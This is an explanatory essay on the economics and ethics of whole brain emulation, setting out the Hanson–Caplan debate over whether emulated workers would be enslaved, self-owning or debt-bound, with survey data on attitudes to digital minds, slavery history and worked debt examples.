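# Whether Emulated Minds Would Be Free Workers or Owned Property

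## What an emulated worker is and what it would mean to own one

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. An emulated worker would act like a person, with a trade and opinions, but it would also be a file that somebody could copy, pause, speed up or delete. If emulations came to do most of the world's work, they might own themselves and earn wages, spend years working off the cost of their creation, or belong to whoever ran the computer. People who have thought about this disagree about which of these would happen and which should.

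Much of the discussion goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, who described such an economy in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he called emulations "uploads", and again in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

### From a brain to a worker

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes three steps for making an emulation. Researchers would first record the living brain to learn how its neurons fire. After death, they would fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, image the slices under an electron microscope and trace each neuron and its connections. They would then build a computer model with the same wiring and adjust its neurons until their firing matched the recordings. Because the second step destroys the brain, Hanson expects the first emulations to come from people who agree to give up their bodies, most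 of them at the peak of a career.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original brain. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably produce a made-up answer, while an emulation would either remember the event or report that it had no memory of it. An employer who ran an emulation would therefore get skills that the person never wrote down, along with the person's temper and possibly a wish to be elsewhere.

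Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting software. A programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding what the program does, and engineers who understood neurons could run a lawyer's brain without knowing how lawyers think. Without that knowledge, they could not easily redesign the lawyer's mind, and Hanson assumes they would have only a limited set of useful tweaks. He leaves open whether the emulation would feel anything, but it would have to act as if it did, and he expects many people to believe that it does.

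Unlike a human worker, an emulation connected to a body or a virtual office could be copied and run at different speeds. Its operator could read out its state and write it to a second computer, creating two minds that start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. One emulation could learn a job and then be copied to make a million workers who already know it. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster, so a year of experience costs about the same whether it takes a year or an afternoon. Running an emulation very slowly would cost very little, and he expects emulations to retire that way.

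Saving and deleting emulations would also be routine. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy for every five minutes of experience. He expects most work to go to copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by the end of it, which would cut costs by a factor of two or three. In his account, such a copy thinks of its ending as a stretch of life that its other copies won't remember, rather than as death. No one knows how many real people would come to see it that way, but those who did would be more likely to be copied.

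### How far the technology has got

By late 2026 the work had reached insects. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the nematode worm and the adult fruit fly, but in the mouse the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In March 2026 a company called Eon Systems, which Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) notes has Hanson as an adviser, announced that it had uploaded a fly. The company's fuller account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest: simplified neurons, hardly any learning, and links between brain and body that the team partly chose by hand. A group at the University of Washington then trained a virtual fly body to walk using the wiring of a worm, as The Transmitter reported in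 *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, so a walking fly is weak evidence of a copied fly brain. "We have not uploaded flies," Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

The mammal projects are larger and further from emulation. The Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, built from general databases of mouse cells and connections. Stanford's "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which Bai (2025) describes in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, predicts how neurons respond to images. A human counterpart began in November 2026. The team plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*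 (2026). The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists non-invasive scanners with millimetre resolution, which is far too coarse to pick out single neurons. The model may predict brain responses well, and the team hopes for finer detail than the scanners record, but it would not be a working copy of any person's brain.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". That timing matters because Hanson assumed that when emulations arrived, other artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human abilities and emulated people's labour would be in high demand. This assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2016. The arguments over free and owned emulations depend on it, or at least on there being plenty of work that people would still pay an emulated person to do.

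### Why copying pushes wages down

Hanson explains the effect with a contract lawyer. In this version, which uses invented numbers, human contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year. An emulation costs $20,000 a year in hardware, energy and upkeep, plus $5,000 a year for the loan that pays for starting a copy. The lawyer has no strong feelings about having copies of herself, and she thinks a copy would find life worth living on $30,000 a year or more.

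The first copy earns close to $150,000, easily repays its loan and is glad to exist, as is the next. But each copy adds a lawyer to the market, so the going rate falls to $120,000, then to $70,000. The scanned lawyer has no reason to stop agreeing to copies until the rate reaches $30,000, and lawyers who refuse to work for that lose their clients. If another capable lawyer would accept $26,000, that lawyer's lineage (all the copies descended from one scanned person) takes over the trade, and the rate settles just above the $25,000 that a copy has to pay out each year.

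One willing person per trade is enough to bring wages down, provided that nobody forcibly stops the copying and the others cannot conspire to hold wages up. High wages attract new workers in the human economy too, but those workers take a couple of decades to raise and train, while emulations can be added as fast as factories can build computers. Hanson predicts that once emulators have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs, and have about a thousand useful mental tweaks to apply, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A wage that just covers those costs is a subsistence wage. An emulated lawyer could therefore still earn up to $80,000, four times the subsistence wage.

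Several things could slow or stop the fall. A lineage that had spent heavily on training might limit its own numbers and charge more, as software firms charge well above the cost of one more copy. Some trades need a variety of ideas, which a thousand copies of one lawyer would not provide. A government could restrict copying, though Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. Poverty in this sense need not mean misery, since virtual comforts are cheap and an emulation need never go hungry or fall ill.

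In this scenario, total wealth rises while pay per worker falls. The gains go to those who own the computers, the loans and the land, and possibly to those who own the workers.

### What there is to own

In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson divides ownership of a person into three property rights that different parties can hold: control over the person's actions, income and pain. An employer buys some of a worker's actions for forty hours a week. A tax office takes a share of the income but doesn't direct how the worker earns it. An army directs nearly everything a conscript does and can punish refusal. Hanson calls someone a slave when others own all three rights, especially if they use them to leave the person little say.

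Emulation adds at least three more rights. The right to copy may be the most valuable of all, because its holder can turn one trained worker into thousands. An emulation that controlled its own working hours but not its scan (the stored data from which it can start) could have to compete with copies it never agreed to. Hanson expects emulations who can veto copies to feel a stronger sense of ownership over their own existence.

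Ownership would also include the right to edit the emulation. In 1994 Hanson foresaw that an experimenter could try crude methods, the equivalent of drugs or even torture, again and again on the same starting state until something worked. He did not advocate this, but he thought that if it was effective, someone somewhere would do it.

The right to end an emulation covers deletion and indefinite pausing. Even where killing an emulation is illegal, one that runs out of money faces what Hanson calls eviction from its brain and body. Hanson supposes that emulations will usually have a right to suicide. An owner who withheld that right could also keep a mind running against its will for as long as the hardware lasted.

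A self-owning emulation legally controls its data, work and income, and may quit. A debt-bound emulation is otherwise free but owes payments, usually for the hardware and training it needed to start. Another party controls what an owned emulation does, what it earns and how it is treated, either by law or in practice.

### Hanson's four packages

These rights tend to come in bundles. The Overcoming Bias post describes four, drawn from the history of slavery and debt.

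A worker under full control has little say over their actions or assets, and the owner uses pain or the threat of it to force them to do specific tasks they dislike. Hanson's historical examples are galley rowing, silver mining and cotton picking. In the emulated version, from his 1994 essay, a thief gets hold of one copy of a person, and there may soon be millions of illicit copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". This could happen without any law permitting it, and the torture would leave no physical marks.

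Under mixed control, the worker decides many of the details of the work, is rarely punished, and keeps some leftover income or status. Hanson finds this arrangement more often among domestic slaves, slaves with good chances to escape or sabotage the work, and slaves in complex jobs where the owner needs attention, judgement or a pleasant manner. An owned emulated engineer, for example, might choose her own methods and keep a tenth of her earnings for a long, slow retirement. Free people accept much the same terms for short periods when they take an ordinary job. Hanson thinks they differ from this sort of slave in how easily they can change jobs, which is a matter of degree.

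In the debt package, the worker owes a loan or a share of income, and otherwise chooses where to live and what to do. Many slaves in the cities of the American South lived roughly like this, paying their owners a fixed sum plus a percentage of what they earned. They were still legally slaves, so the package a worker lives under does not determine whether someone legally owns that worker. The lawyer's copies, who must repay $5,000 a year, live under the same package, but no one legally owns them. Hanson suggests that lenders might discourage deliberate default by refusing anyone whose fellow copy had defaulted on purpose, or by lending to the whole lineage at once.

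In a ransom, the owner sells the rights over a worker back to the worker or the worker's associates. Some slaves bought their freedom with leftover earnings they had saved, and some families paid for the return of a captive. Often the payment turns the old rights into a debt, held by someone better placed to motivate and watch the worker. A lineage of emulations could pool its wages to buy out a member owned by a firm. But unlike in older ransoms, the firm could hand over the running copy, keep the scan and start the same person again, so the buyers would need some proof that no other copy of the data remained.

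Hanson says that which package an owner or lender would prefer depends on factors such as the cost of watching and restraining the worker, the risk of sabotage, the effect of pain on effort, and how much the worker knows about the job that the owner does not. He regards full control as the main reason to dislike slavery. He argues that the other packages come much closer to what people choose freely, and he does not find them strongly objectionable when people do choose them.

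### Where the views part

The economist Bryan Caplan expects emulations to be docile slaves, since owners could copy the most obedient minds. Hanson expects most emulations to own themselves or work off a debt, because motivated workers do better at complex jobs and being owned tends to weaken motivation. He expects owners to keep full control only in small parts of the economy.

Others doubt that the legal label would matter much. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, an owner can take little that a landlord or lender would not get anyway, and Hanson holds that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery. This argument applies better to income than to pain, copying and deletion, which an owner might control even if the profit were small.

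The remaining view is that if an emulation has a person's mind, the law should give it a person's rights, whatever the market would favour. Hanson makes a prudential argument for a similar policy in his 1994 essay, warning that treating uploads as property "might be especially unwise" because sharply segregated classes have a record of revolt. The moral case does not depend on that risk or on any forecast about wages. Someone who agrees with Caplan about what an unregulated market would produce can also hold this view, and would have more reason than most to want the law in place before the first scan.

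## The case that most emulations would be slaves

Caplan made this case in blog posts about *The Age of Em* in the summer of 2016, during a public argument with his colleague Hanson that lasted several weeks. By July, Hanson understood him to mean that "all ems would be fully slaves with no human personality", "em" being Hanson's word for an emulation. Caplan replied that this overstated his position, and that "a large majority" of emulations are likely to be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

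The weaker claim is harder to refute. A few thousand self-owning lawyers would disprove the first version but not the second, and the word "effectively" seems to cover workers whom nobody legally owns but who cannot refuse an order. Hanson's paraphrase did have some basis. Caplan had marked what he thought was wrong in sample passages of the book, and *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson's response, quotes him as writing that "ems own nothing". Hanson had also hedged, saying in an exchange on Econlib, the economics site where Caplan then blogged, that he was "careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves" but saw no good reason to expect that most would be. Both men expect some ems to be slaves, but they disagree about whether most would be.

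### Caplan's five premises

Caplan thinks most people would not regard emulations as human, and so the law would not either. His reason is that empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, which is why they feel only mild concern for other animals, even large mammals.

Humans would be in charge at first, choosing which brains to copy and the conditions each copy woke up in. If neither conscience nor law restrained them, they would choose out of self-interest, and slavery would be one of the options.

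They might still decide against it, since past owners often found leniency profitable. Caplan's third premise is that, morals and law aside, the only selfish reason to go easy on workers is not knowing what they can do. An overseer who sets the quota too low gets less work than he could. If he sets it too high, he punishes people who are already doing their best. Caplan's extreme case is an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output and then has to kill nine-tenths of his slaves. Owners who didn't know what their slaves could do mixed rewards with their threats.

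Copying would remove the owner's ignorance of how much a worker can do. An owner could test a few dozen copies of the contract lawyer, learn how much she can do when her life depends on it, and hold every later copy to that standard under threat of pain. No copy could credibly claim to be a weaker lawyer than the others. Caplan thinks fear would work even on skilled minds as long as they couldn't quit, and he cites the scientists who built Stalin's bomb.

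Finally, he sees nothing that would later free the emulations. The more of them there are, the more it would cost to treat them all better. Because owners would breed them for docility, as farmers do with livestock, he sees little danger of organised revolt.

The argument depends heavily on that last step. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, his first critique, Caplan considered emulations with ordinary human temperaments, as in Hanson's scenario. Fast emulations could live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humans' property, he put the chance of a seizure within the year at around 40 per cent. That corresponds to about a hundred generations, since 1 − 0.995^100 is roughly 0.39. The same calculation applies to a slave economy running at that speed. To keep the yearly risk down to 1 per cent, owners would need emulations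 docile enough that the risk per generation was about one in 10,000, fifty times lower than in Caplan's example.

Speed also makes slaves hard to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, wrote that if an owner checked on fast workers once a day, three or four years might pass for them between checks. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Emulated managers would have to supervise them, and he could not see what would stop emulations from starting their own company and growing rich before any human reacted. An owner could run all the emulations more slowly, but would then have to compete with owners who didn't.

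### Why Caplan would welcome it

Caplan doubts that emulations would feel anything. In another Econlib post, he asked, "But why would mere simulations be conscious, anyway?" If they aren't conscious, he calls his scenario "a great outcome", because humans would be enormously rich and safe and the emulations would not suffer. If they are, he accepts that even the lives Hanson describes would be "hard, if not hellish".

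Caplan's forecast doesn't depend on whether emulations would be conscious, because a threat of pain works on anything that acts as though it fears pain, as an emulation would. But whether their treatment would be wrong depends entirely on whether they are conscious. Dan Hill, one of Caplan's readers, asked which part of a human mind would have to be left out to make a perfect substitute that isn't conscious, and Caplan doesn't name one in his posts. If he is right about the economics and wrong about consciousness, the result would be slavery on a larger scale than any in history.

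### What sympathy does

In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tried to identify the source of the disagreement. The title refers to an exercise in which someone states an opponent's view well enough for the opponent to accept it as his own. Hanson listed nine things he thought Caplan believed would happen in a world without sympathy, and Caplan graded each one on Econlib.

Caplan agreed that sympathy has a huge influence on society, even between people who have never met. He accepted that without it, courts would often favour different parties, and a modern slave would earn an owner much more than the same person earns as a free worker, because workers win a large share of what they produce by threatening to quit. He denied that the United States would invade and enslave Canada tomorrow, since there are prudent reasons not to, but he thinks few Americans would consider it even if it were profitable.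 He also denied that most of the world would be enslaved, because that would have taken many more wars ending in total defeat.

In his comments on history, he distinguishes two protections that slaves sometimes had. He thinks owners treated domestic slaves better because they sympathised with people they saw every day. Overseers saw field slaves every day too, but owners picked overseers for their lack of sympathy. Artisans and city slaves did better because owners couldn't tell how much they could produce. An emulation would have neither protection, since its owner would know its abilities and feel nothing for it.

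Hanson instead thinks slaves in complex jobs got milder treatment because they worked better that way. He also thinks courts mostly favour the more efficient outcome, though sympathy distorts their decisions a little. If he is right, most emulations might be free even if the public cared nothing for them, because employers would gain little by owning them. The treatment of domestic slaves doesn't show whether sympathy or self-interest mattered more, since a family might treat a live-in cook well because they are fond of her or because she could poison their food.

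Hanson had also assumed that Caplan expected people to feel about as much for emulations as for other mammals. Caplan said he expects people to treat emulations worse than that, "closer to the way we treat videogame characters", because the line between animal and machine matters so much to human feeling. His evidence was *The Twilight Zone*, a television series in which characters change their attitude the moment they learn that something human-looking is a machine. A reader called Kenny replied that television is extremely weak evidence, and cited a short story in which a man feels terrible guilt after hurting a small robot that shrieks.

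### What people say about digital minds

Surveys are more informative, though they mostly ask about artificial intelligence in general. The longest-running is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which a think tank began in the United States in 2021. Its researchers define "sentient" as able to have good and bad experiences.

The newest survey wave dates from November and December 2024. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared 1,099 American adults recruited to match the census with 1,510 from Prolific, an online platform that many academics use. In the census-matched group, concern for how people treat sentient AIs averaged 3.98 on a scale from 1 to 7, almost exactly neutral. In the same group, 66 per cent wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, against 57 per cent on Prolific. The Prolific group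 also showed less moral concern for AI, so studies that rely on the platform may understate the public's concern.

Support for a ban is ambiguous evidence for Caplan's view. Some people may want a ban because they fear sentient machines, and others because they would pity them. Neither group has said what the law should do with a mind that already exists.

Experts expect the public to be divided. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of 67 forecasters that asked what share of citizens would come to believe that digital minds should have basic protection from harm. The median answer among the 50 who responded was 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. Their reasons for expecting more support included direct contact with digital minds and the ability of such minds to plead their case in human language, which emulated humans would have from the start.

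Uploading itself is unpopular. In mid-2023, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked 1,099 American adults whether they supported people using future technology to upload their minds into computers. A second question had them weigh longer life and greater intelligence against the worry that uploaded people would no longer be "truly human". The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 59 per cent were opposed. Someone can oppose uploading and still think it wrong to own an uploaded person, but the figure suggests that the first volunteers would come from a minority.

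Religious and existential beliefs may affect who is in that minority. In the experiment behind *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, participants read about a scientist who successfully uploads his mind, then rated the morality of his decision on nine seven-point items. Their beliefs about the afterlife and their sense of meaning in life predicted how much they approved. This experiment too measured what people think of the choice to upload, not how they would treat the uploaded mind.

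The closest evidence on emulations comes from earlier waves of AIMS, which asked how much moral concern people felt for particular kinds of AI, including "exact digital copies of human brains". *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2023) questioned 1,169 adults in spring 2023 and found that concern for brain copies differed significantly from concern for every other kind. The forum summary of the late 2021 AIMS survey shows the direction of the difference, with average concern at 3.33 for brain copies and 2.46 for AI characters in video games. People evidently do not group the two together, though Caplan expects them to.

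*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports that only 48 per cent of the 1,232 adults surveyed in the 2021 wave agreed that sentient AIs belong in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. Animals scored significantly higher on the same question. However, the comparison covers sentient AIs as a group, and brain copies might have scored higher.

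Americans are much more willing to protect sentient AIs from cruelty than to grant them freedom. In 2021, almost 82 per cent supported protecting sentient AIs from people who deliberately caused them pain. But most also thought AIs should be subservient to humans, and more people supported a ban on creating sentient AIs than a ban on making them work without their consent. In 2023, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, while 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. The pattern may not be limited to Americans. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* cites surveys from the United States, Japan, China and Thailand in which only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots.

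If people felt the same way about emulations, the law might treat them somewhat as it treats livestock, banning cruelty but not ownership. Pauketat and colleagues raise a similar worry about sentient AIs in general. Half of what Caplan predicts would then come true. Owners could still decide where an emulation worked and keep its wages, but they could not legally enforce a quota with "horrible pain", which his fourth premise relies on.

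The respondents also had nothing at stake when they answered. Their views might harden if they were offered cheap legal work from an owned emulation of a lawyer, or soften if they met one who remembered their wedding.

### Whether the first volunteers protect later copies

Hanson's main reply to Caplan's opening premises starts from the fact that the first scans would destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, his summary of the dispute, he argues that the first people scanned would either regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or be killed against their will. He expects them to be volunteers from a world that forbids slavery. They would not be planning to become slaves, and their society would at first try to prevent their enslavement.

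This weakens the second premise. A firm that wanted to emulate a leading lawyer would have to offer her terms, but Caplan writes as if humans could take whichever brains they liked. A private promise would give her little protection, because she would be dead when it came due and her emulation might have no right to sue. So she would want the law to recognise her emulation before she agreed. Once courts had recognised one emulation, they would need a reason to refuse to recognise its copies.

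But the dilemma doesn't apply to everyone. Since researchers would scan the brain only after death, a donor who shared Caplan's view of consciousness could leave her brain to a laboratory, as people now donate their organs, and ask for no terms. Another of Caplan's readers, Matt Cederholm, suggested copying people who enjoy servitude. Such people might accept bad terms. Hanson expects scanners to move on soon to "the most promising young children", who could hardly bargain for themselves.

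Even a careful volunteer might not negotiate terms for every copy of herself. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, notes that some supporters of emulation regard each branch as a distinct person from the moment it splits off, so ending it would be a death. A volunteer who believed this would have reason to insist on terms for all her copies, but one who cared only that some version of her lived well might sign away the rest.

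A volunteer's bargaining power would also last only until employers had enough good scans, perhaps the thousand or so competing workers in Hanson's wage forecast. After that, a firm would lose little from a reputation for mistreating copies. The early scans would still be in storage, subject to whatever law then applied.

Hanson concedes much of this. On Overcoming Bias, he admits that he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery would stay the same. If the law came to allow slavery, he adds, copies of a single productive emulation that someone owned "could fill a whole slave sector". The first volunteers' expectations would therefore protect later copies only as long as the law did. His forecast rests mainly on his view that, for most jobs, employers would have little use for such a sector.

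## The case that most emulations would own themselves or work off a debt

In 2016, after quickly reviewing the literature on slavery that Caplan had told him to read, Hanson gave his reasons for doubting that most emulations would be slaves. He argued that slaves have usually been a minority and that most of the conditions that once made slavery profitable are disappearing. An emulation that ran short of money could run more slowly instead of selling itself, and an investor could profit from lending to an emulation without owning it.

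### How common slavery has been

Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, and make up 0.3 per cent of the world's population today. He adds that foragers kept no slaves.

The Roman figure is a fair guess. Surviving census returns from Roman Egypt list 118 slaves among 1,084 people, or 11 per cent. The share was probably much higher in Italy, and we have no comparable records for most of the empire. Scheidel (2011), in *The Roman slave supply*, calls the total number of slaves "at best only dimly perceptible".

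A minority of that size could still be central to an economy. *Among slave systems*, a chapter on late Roman slavery, distinguishes the many societies that had some slaves from the very few in which slaves did much of the essential productive work. It places fourth-century Rome in the second group, partly because slave labour was one of the main ways the rich made money.

The Southern figure is wrong. The economic historian Bradley Hansen pointed out in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that slaves made up from 25 per cent of the population in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. The 1860 census counted 3.5 million slaves in the eleven states that later formed the Confederacy, 39 per cent of their population. Including the slave states that stayed in the Union lowers the share to 32 per cent.

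The main source for the present day, *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the UN agencies ILO and IOM and the human rights group Walk Free, estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. That is 0.35 per cent of the world's population, close to Hanson's 0.3 per cent. Including the 22 million people in forced marriages would raise the share to about 0.6 per cent. There seems to be no newer count. Walk Free's *Global findings* page still gives the 2021 total of about 50 million, and Westerby's *Trafficking and Modern Slavery* (2026) uses the same figure.

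Hanson also wrote that most of today's slaves are in debt bondage. According to the 2022 report, debt bondage is present in only a fifth of forced labour exploitation, a category that leaves out commercial sexual exploitation and work imposed by states. The share ranges from 43 per cent in mining to 14 per cent in manufacturing.

Slaves were a minority in the South as a whole, so Hanson's general claim still holds after the correction. But a share of two-fifths is a very different precedent from a tenth, and how the South reached that share matters for emulations.

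### Why slaves were a minority

Hanson says that most slaves in history were war captives. Their numbers usually dwindled until the next war, because interest rates were too high for owners to wait for a child to grow up and learn to work. Many owners found it cheaper to work slaves to death and buy more.

The American South was unusual in that interest rates were low, peace lasted a long time, and a federal ban on importing slaves gave planters a strong motive to raise them from birth. Owners there could afford to do so, and slaves became a much larger share of the population.

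An owner with a trained emulation and some spare computers could copy it to produce more enslaved emulations with almost no effort, rather than capturing slaves in war or spending twenty years raising them. Hanson concedes that copies of one owned emulation could fill a whole slave sector, but he thinks the demand for slaves would matter far more than how easily they could be produced.

This concession weakens the historical argument more than the error about the South does. The Roman share depended both on how many captives the armies could deliver and on how many slaves landowners wanted. Without that limit on supply, past shares are weak evidence about future ones, and Hanson has to show that employers wouldn't want slaves.

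### What employers would want

Hanson lists several things besides moral disapproval and political agreement that now discourage slavery: stronger states, fewer wars, better credit markets, rising wealth, more automation, more complex jobs, and workplaces that are easier to sabotage. He expects most of these to continue in a world of emulations. Most jobs there would be complex, and he thinks owning workers outright and driving them with pain would be inefficient for such jobs. Looser arrangements would suit these jobs better, but they work about as well with free people, who are better motivated, so he concludes that debt "should be good enough."

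Hanson names one change that would favor slavery: monitoring workers and preventing their escape are getting easier, and would get easier still with emulations. An owner could record everything an emulation did, pause it at any moment and keep it on a machine with no outside connection. In the South, buyers paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, so the risk of escape must have lowered what slaves were worth. That risk also won some slaves milder treatment, as Hanson notes, but emulated slaves might lose that advantage.

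Easier monitoring could help the authorities too. Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* that a short-lived copy of a police officer could search private records and report only the crimes it found. That would make hidden slaves easier to find, but only where slavery was illegal.

Hanson predicts that slavery will keep declining if all these trends continue in the same proportions. He doesn't estimate how much each trend matters, and at least two are doubtful. He says that wealth per emulation would fall, and in his book he expects large emulation cities to fight fewer small wars but more big ones.

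Credit can also help either the worker or the buyer. Hanson briefly considers whether Southern slaves stayed slaves because credit markets failed, though he thinks it more plausible that coercion was especially productive on plantations. Bradley Hansen replies that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped planters buy slaves. A worker can borrow her own purchase price only if the law lets her sign for the loan and keep what she earns, and without those rights good credit mainly helps the buyer.

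A richer economy with more complex jobs has not been enough to end forced labour. Its estimated rate rose slightly between 2016 and 2021, from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand people, and private employers and traffickers accounted for the whole increase. More than half of all forced labour was in upper-middle-income or high-income countries. However, five years is a short period, and even the higher rate is tiny by the standards of 1860.

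Some owners also want status, sex or power over someone, which no loan could give them. Rich Romans took crowds of slaves to the baths and the theatre to display their wealth, and sexual exploitation was part of Roman slavery. Hanson thinks people overrate sex as a motive in the South, since white men fathered only 1 to 2 per cent of slave babies. Bradley Hansen answers that in one set of interviews as many as 10 per cent of former slaves reported a white father, and that even the lower figure could involve a large share of owners. Today an estimated 6.3 million people are in forced commercial sexual exploitation. Hanson's argument about efficient work applies to employers who want a task done, such as drafting a contract, but it applies much less to people with these other motives.

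### Slowing down instead of selling oneself

Historically, people sometimes sold themselves or their children in hard times because the alternative was starvation. Hanson argues that low wages need not force many emulations to do the same, because an emulation can become poorer by running more slowly and stay free.

The contract lawyer's copy costs $20,000 a year to run at human speed and would cost about $20 a year at a thousandth of that speed. Savings of $10,000 would run her for six months at full speed or for 500 years at the slow one. She would experience six months either way, but at the slow speed she would have centuries to find work, help or a better market. Hanson warns, however, that slow emulations depend on the society around them staying stable for that long.

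### A copy that starts life in debt

In his 1994 essay, Hanson says that if wages are high enough, a person might agree to be copied even though the copy would start out owing the price of its own brain and body. The original or an outside investor might lend the money. Hanson adds that the deal could share the risk, more like a joint investment than a simple loan.

Suppose that starting a copy of the lawyer costs $20,000, and that a lender advances this at 8 per cent interest over five years. The repayments come to about $5,000 a year. With running costs of $20,000, her position depends on the wage:

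| Yearly wage | Left after running costs | Left after the $5,000 repayment | Shortest time to clear the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $130,000 | $125,000 | 2 months |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | a little over 2 years |
| $25,000 | $5,000 | nothing | 5 years |
| $22,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 short | 21 years |
| $21,600 | $1,600 | $3,400 short | never |

The last column assumes that she puts everything above her running costs into the loan. At $21,600 that only covers the interest.

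The $25,000 row shows why an investor might not care about owning her. An owner would still have to spend $20,000 to start her and $20,000 a year to run her, and would be left with the same $5,000 that the lender collects. To earn more, the owner would need to get more work out of her or spend less on her. At $30,000, an owner could take the extra $5,000 that a free worker would keep, but high returns would encourage more copying, which would push the wage back down.

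Hanson wanted these loans to support ordinary humans as well. Human wages would fall along with everyone else's, but people who held shares in the lending firms could live on the repayments and grow richer without working. This would require a large part of emulations' wages to go to their lenders, which he thought could happen if emulations competed enough with each other and the law didn't restrict investors too much.

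The burden of the debt depends on how far wages stay above running costs. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) asked whether Hanson meant 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence. Hanson, apparently, replied on the page with a guess that 10 per cent is typical. For the lawyer, that means a wage of $22,000, the row in which repayment takes 21 years and leaves her nothing extra in the meantime. A lender who expected that wage and wanted the money back in five years would advance only about $8,000. So at that wage, either copies must cost very little to start or their debts will last for decades.

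Even a sensible loan could become harder to repay. Suppose the lawyer borrows $20,000 when the wage is $25,000, and then the cost of starting a copy halves. New copies can get by on $22,500, so the wage falls to about that level. She still owes the old amount but can pay only $2,500 a year, so she needs thirteen years to repay it instead of five. Under a joint investment, in which the investor took a share of whatever she earned above her costs, she would pay less and the investor would bear part of the loss.

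### When the debt becomes bondage

Debt alone does not make someone a bonded worker. The ILO, Walk Free and IOM define debt bondage as coercing people to work against their will to repay an employer or recruiter, or manipulating a debt to make them accept work they would otherwise refuse. Debt bondage often comes with withheld wages and confiscated documents, according to Westerby.

Much therefore depends on who holds the loan. If the lawyer owes money to a bank, she can change employers, and another bank may offer her better terms. If a single firm lends to her, employs her and rents her the hardware she runs on, it can add charges faster than she pays them off, and she can't argue without risking the loss of that hardware. Physical force might be unnecessary, because an emulation with no savings would miss a rent payment on its hardware if the firm withheld a month's wages. Among adults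 in forced labour exploitation today, 36 per cent are held by unpaid wages and about a fifth by threats of dismissal, while fewer than 4 per cent face physical violence.

Some people today are born into bondage because of debts their ancestors supposedly owed. Hanson's remedies for default could have a similar effect on emulations. If lenders lend to a lineage as a whole, a new copy may owe money because of another copy she has never met. If they refuse anyone whose relative has deliberately defaulted, she may be unable to borrow at all. Hanson expects copies to trust one another more than families or identical twins do, so they might accept shared debts as business partners do. In discussing fines for crimes, he also suggests that a lineage could insure itself against its members' conduct, and the same could work for loans. But business partners can leave, and a copy who could never leave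 her lineage's debts would be closer to a child born into bondage.

Bankruptcy matters most where wages have fallen. A bankrupt human keeps her body, but in Hanson's 1994 essay, emulations who run out of money lose theirs. Running more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because interest builds up over calendar time. At 8 per cent, an unpaid debt doubles every nine years, which the lawyer running at a thousandth of human speed would experience as a little over three days. Interest rates could be far higher, since Hanson estimates in *Caplan Debate Status* that the emulation economy would double every month.

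So Hanson's two safeguards conflict. Slowing down protects an emulation who owes nothing, but most new copies would start out owing money. A bankruptcy law could reconcile the two safeguards by cancelling debts that a copy cannot pay and protecting the few dollars a year that a slow existence costs. Lenders would then charge more, and fewer copies would be made. In his essay, Hanson calls for laws that let investors collect, but he doesn't discuss laws that would release debtors from their debts.

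### Segregation and revolt

The 1994 essay also explains Hanson's warning about revolt by comparing uploads who refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital with short people who rose up one night to kill all the tall ones. Many groups could take over by force if they acted together, but they rarely try. Short people know that another group might be next, and "some of their best friends are tall people".

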